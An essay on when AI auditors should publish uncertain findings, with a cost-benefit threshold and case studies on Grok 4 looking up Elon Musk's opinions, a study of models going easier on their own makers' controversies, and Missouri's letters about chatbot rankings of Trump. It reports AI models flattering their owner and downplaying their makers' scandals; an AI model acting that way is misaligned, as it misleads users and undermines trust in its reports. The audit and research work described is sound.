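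People who see a correction usually accept it. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* and found that, on average, the false claim had only a small effect after correction. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and worse after a delay. An auditor that quickly corrects its own mistake can therefore undo much of the damage among readers it can still reach. However, participants in these experiments are shown the correction, while newspaper readers have to come across it themselves.

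The evidence on whether false alarms discredit later warnings is mixed, and the best of it concerns tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. But in a survey of 4,162 people in the Southeast, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the local rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. Users can also lose trust in an auditor if they later learn that it knew about a real problem and told nobody.

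### A threshold for publishing

None of these objections defeats its premise entirely, so the decision depends on how the costs compare. Let p be the probability that a finding is true, B the benefit of publishing it if it is true, and H the harm of publishing it if it is false. Publishing then has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)H, and staying silent has a value of zero. Publishing is better when

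p > H / (B + H)

Suppose a false report that names F would do four times as much harm as a true one would do good. The threshold is then 4/5, or 80%, and the group's first result is far below it at 46%. If leaving out F's name cuts H to half of B, the threshold drops to 0.5/1.5, or one third, and the same result passes. But leaving out the name also makes the report less useful, and if that halved the benefit too, the threshold would be 50% and the result would narrowly fail.

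Nobody can measure B and H precisely, but the rule is still useful. An auditor who wants to publish at 46% has to claim that a false report would do less harm than a true one would do good, and other people can dispute that claim.

The rule compares publishing now with never publishing, but omits the option of testing again first. The table adds that option, assuming the second test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The values are in units of B and assume that leaving out the name does not reduce the benefit.

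| Choice | F named (H = 4) | F not named (H = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | −1.70 | +0.19 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |
| Test again, publish only if positive | +0.26 | +0.35 |

The rule allows the group to publish at once if it leaves out the name, but even then the group does better to test again first, unless the delay would remove more than about 45% of the warning's benefit. A warning about career advice loses almost none of its benefit in two days. A two-week delay would make a warning about an election ten days away useless, because it would come out after the vote.

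The rule also doesn't account for who bears the harm. With F, the same people stand to gain from a true report and lose from a false one, so it is reasonable to ask some of them what odds they would accept. With a report about a developer, users benefit and the company bears the harm. The auditor has little at stake unless someone sues, and may enjoy the attention, so it should be suspicious of its own estimate when H is conveniently small.

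Finally, the claims about output, disposition, cause and intent each need their own probability.

### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison paid $22.50 for an account to check. As Willison (2025) recounts in *Grok*, a post on his blog, he asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. Grok displayed its reasoning as it worked. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, noted that it was checking whether his views could guide the answer, and replied "Israel".

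Willison got this result on his first attempt and had seen examples from two other people. He published the prompt, the full reasoning and a link to the conversation. He also reported a case that didn't fit, in which Grok had searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

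So when he published on 11 July, it was practically certain that Grok 4 sometimes did this. With p near 100%, almost any estimate of B and H favors publishing. The cause was much less certain. Willison found no mention of Musk in the system prompt that Grok repeated to him. His best guess was that Grok did this because it had information that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI, and he thought there was a good chance nobody had intended the result. Musk was the possible beneficiary, and a less careful writer could easily have accused him of ordering it.

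xAI replied on 15 July. It confirmed the behavior, gave an explanation close to Willison's guess, and published a change to the system prompt that told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Anyone could check the change, though the explanation rests on the company's word.

Ten working days' notice would have delayed Willison's post until 25 July and protected nobody, because other users were already sharing examples of the same behavior. Running the test a few dozen more times would have helped more. The Decoder (2025) reported that several users had reproduced the searches, on abortion and immigration as well as Israel, but a handful of successes doesn't give a rate. The Associated Press wrote that Grok would "sometimes" search for Musk's stance, but The Star's headline on the same story, *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for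 billionaire mogul's views* (2025), left out "sometimes". A measured rate, such as a hypothetical "14 of 40 attempts", would have been harder to omit.

The fix got less attention than the finding. The abstract of a 2026 paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, describes a model that "systematically" consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. It doesn't mention that xAI changed the prompt within a week, or that users could see the searches. But the fix may have been narrow. In November 2025, *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) described Grok insisting that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. That could have a different cause, but the July change clearly hadn't stopped Grok from flattering its owner.

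### Models that play down their makers' controversies

Researchers gave a later version, Grok 4.3, a blog post about the searches and asked how a user should treat xAI as a result. Grok answered that no changes were needed because the episode had been "a transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had fixed.

The test was part of *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), a study of whether models go easier on their own makers' controversies than on other companies'. Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the *New York Times* and links upvoted on Hacker News, a technology forum. They gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, with 25 different requests, such as to summarize the story, assess its accuracy or say whether the user should boycott the company. Model judges scored each answer's tone, content and completeness from 1 to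 5.

A simple comparison of scores would mislead, because one company's scandals may be worse than another's and some models are kinder to everybody. Finke and Casper therefore modeled each score as a sum:

score = average + model + story + judge + request + θ × own company + noise

The terms for model, story, judge and request account for the usual effect of each. "Own company" is +½ if the story is about the company that made the model and −½ if it isn't. θ measures how much a company's models favor it beyond those usual effects. It is scaled so that 1 would mean the best possible score on every story about the model's own company and the worst on every other story. The last column converts θ into points on the judges' scale.

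| Company | θ | 95% confidence interval | Points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 | +0.59 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 | +0.33 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 | +0.19 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 | +0.14 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 | +0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 | −0.04 |

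For the top four, p was below 0.00001 after a correction for testing seven companies. Finke and Casper also checked whether the judges favored their own makers and found no sign that they did. The results barely changed when they allowed for stories that broke after a model's training data ended.

This is far stronger evidence than a first test usually provides. The researchers preregistered the design and released the code and the list of stories. They also disclosed their mistakes, including two reversed scoring rules and a script that assumed a ten-point scale. But the tiny p-values come from shuffling individual answers, so they don't show how much the result would change with different stories. The study used at most 15 stories about DeepSeek and 12 about Alibaba, so a few unusual ones could strongly affect the result.

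A second team got a partly different result in *Value Leakage* (2026), where a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models favored Anthropic, as in *Corporate Loyalty*, but GPT models were neutral and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The neutral GPT result is a reason to write "OpenAI's models go easier on OpenAI's controversies" rather than "OpenAI's models favor OpenAI". It doesn't refute the earlier finding about OpenAI, because forecasting a crash is very different from discussing a scandal, and a model may take the question to be about the particular company's prospects.

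Finke and Casper named all seven companies. They had little choice, because a report about "four leading developers" would also have cast suspicion on the other three, Google, Meta and Alibaba. If the chance that the four results are real is 90%, which seems conservative, the results pass even the 80% threshold.

The evidence doesn't support any claim about motive, however. Finke and Casper offer three explanations: a company may have deliberately trained its models to protect it, it may have done so by accident (for instance, by training on its employees' writing), or the models may have developed the tendency on their own. They state that their experiments don't show which is right. Yet "loyalty" in the title suggests an allegiance, and elsewhere they write that some models "seem to pursue the goal" of protecting their companies' reputations. The evidence would have supported a title about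 models going easier on their makers.

The paper closes by inviting the companies to study and report on how they shape their models' views of them, but its main text contains no company's reply. Giving the companies two weeks' notice would have done users little harm, since some of the models had been in use for more than a year. Anthropic, for example, could have responded to one odd detail. A keyword search suggested that 22% of Claude models' answers about Anthropic expressed doubt that the story was real, compared with 9% of their answers about other companies. Some Claude models, and no others, also warned users about their conflict of interest. Notice probably wouldn't have changed the numbers, but an answer about training might have ruled out one of the three explanations.

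### Missouri's letters about Trump's ranking

On 23 June 2025 a conservative group asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported that Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Donald Trump last, Grok and DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer.

This is very little evidence of bias. The group described a single prompt and did not report repeating it. If the five chatbots that answered had each shuffled the names at random, at least three would have put Trump last about 6% of the time. Chatbots don't answer at random, and the three that ranked him last may well do so every time. But even that wouldn't show that they were wrong, because there is no agreed correct ranking.

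Sixteen days later Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) suggested that the company might be deceiving consumers under state law. He asked for all its documents on why its chatbot had ranked Trump unfavorably, and wrote that three chatbots, "including Microsoft's own Copilot", had rated Trump "dead last". Copilot had refused to give a ranking. The group's article, linked in the letter's first footnote, reports the refusal in its opening paragraphs, and the Washington Examiner had also mentioned it.

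The error is visible even within the Missouri Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, which accuses four chatbots of "deeply misleading answers" but lists only three that ranked Trump last. Bailey has since left office, as the free-speech group FIRE notes in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*. His successor's website still carries the release, including its reference to Copilot.

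OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond when Platformer contacted them for *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. Microsoft had a simple and complete answer to the accusation but apparently chose not to give it to the reporter. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that companies may prefer to appease officials even when the law is on their side. If she is right, an auditor can't count on a developer to correct a false claim once a government has adopted it.

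There was better evidence for the letters' wider suspicion of political bias. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. That doesn't prove unfairness or intent, but a state official worried about political bias could have cited this kind of test instead of a single question about one man.

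The threshold rule leads to different decisions for different claims in the letters. "Three chatbots ranked Trump last when a group asked them once" was well supported, and anyone could publish it. The test provided no support for the claim that the companies had trained their chatbots to distort facts. The Forward reported that, according to experts, without evidence from inside the companies, such answers often reflect the conflicting material on the internet. A mistake by the attorney general could also do more harm than a blogger's, because he can investigate and sue. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that he could not lawfully use that threat to change how chatbots rank the president.

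More officials may soon want findings like these. In July 2026 the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy under which companies could be breaking the law if they distort their models' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that the agency had not said whether or when it would adopt the policy. Under such a policy, claims about intent would matter most, and those are the claims audits are worst at supporting.

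Bailey's office had no reason to hurry, because no election was near and users who disliked the ranking could see it for themselves. In a week, his staff could have asked each chatbot the question fifty times in several wordings to find out whether the answers were stable. They could also have checked their claims about Microsoft by sending the company a draft or reading the article they were citing.
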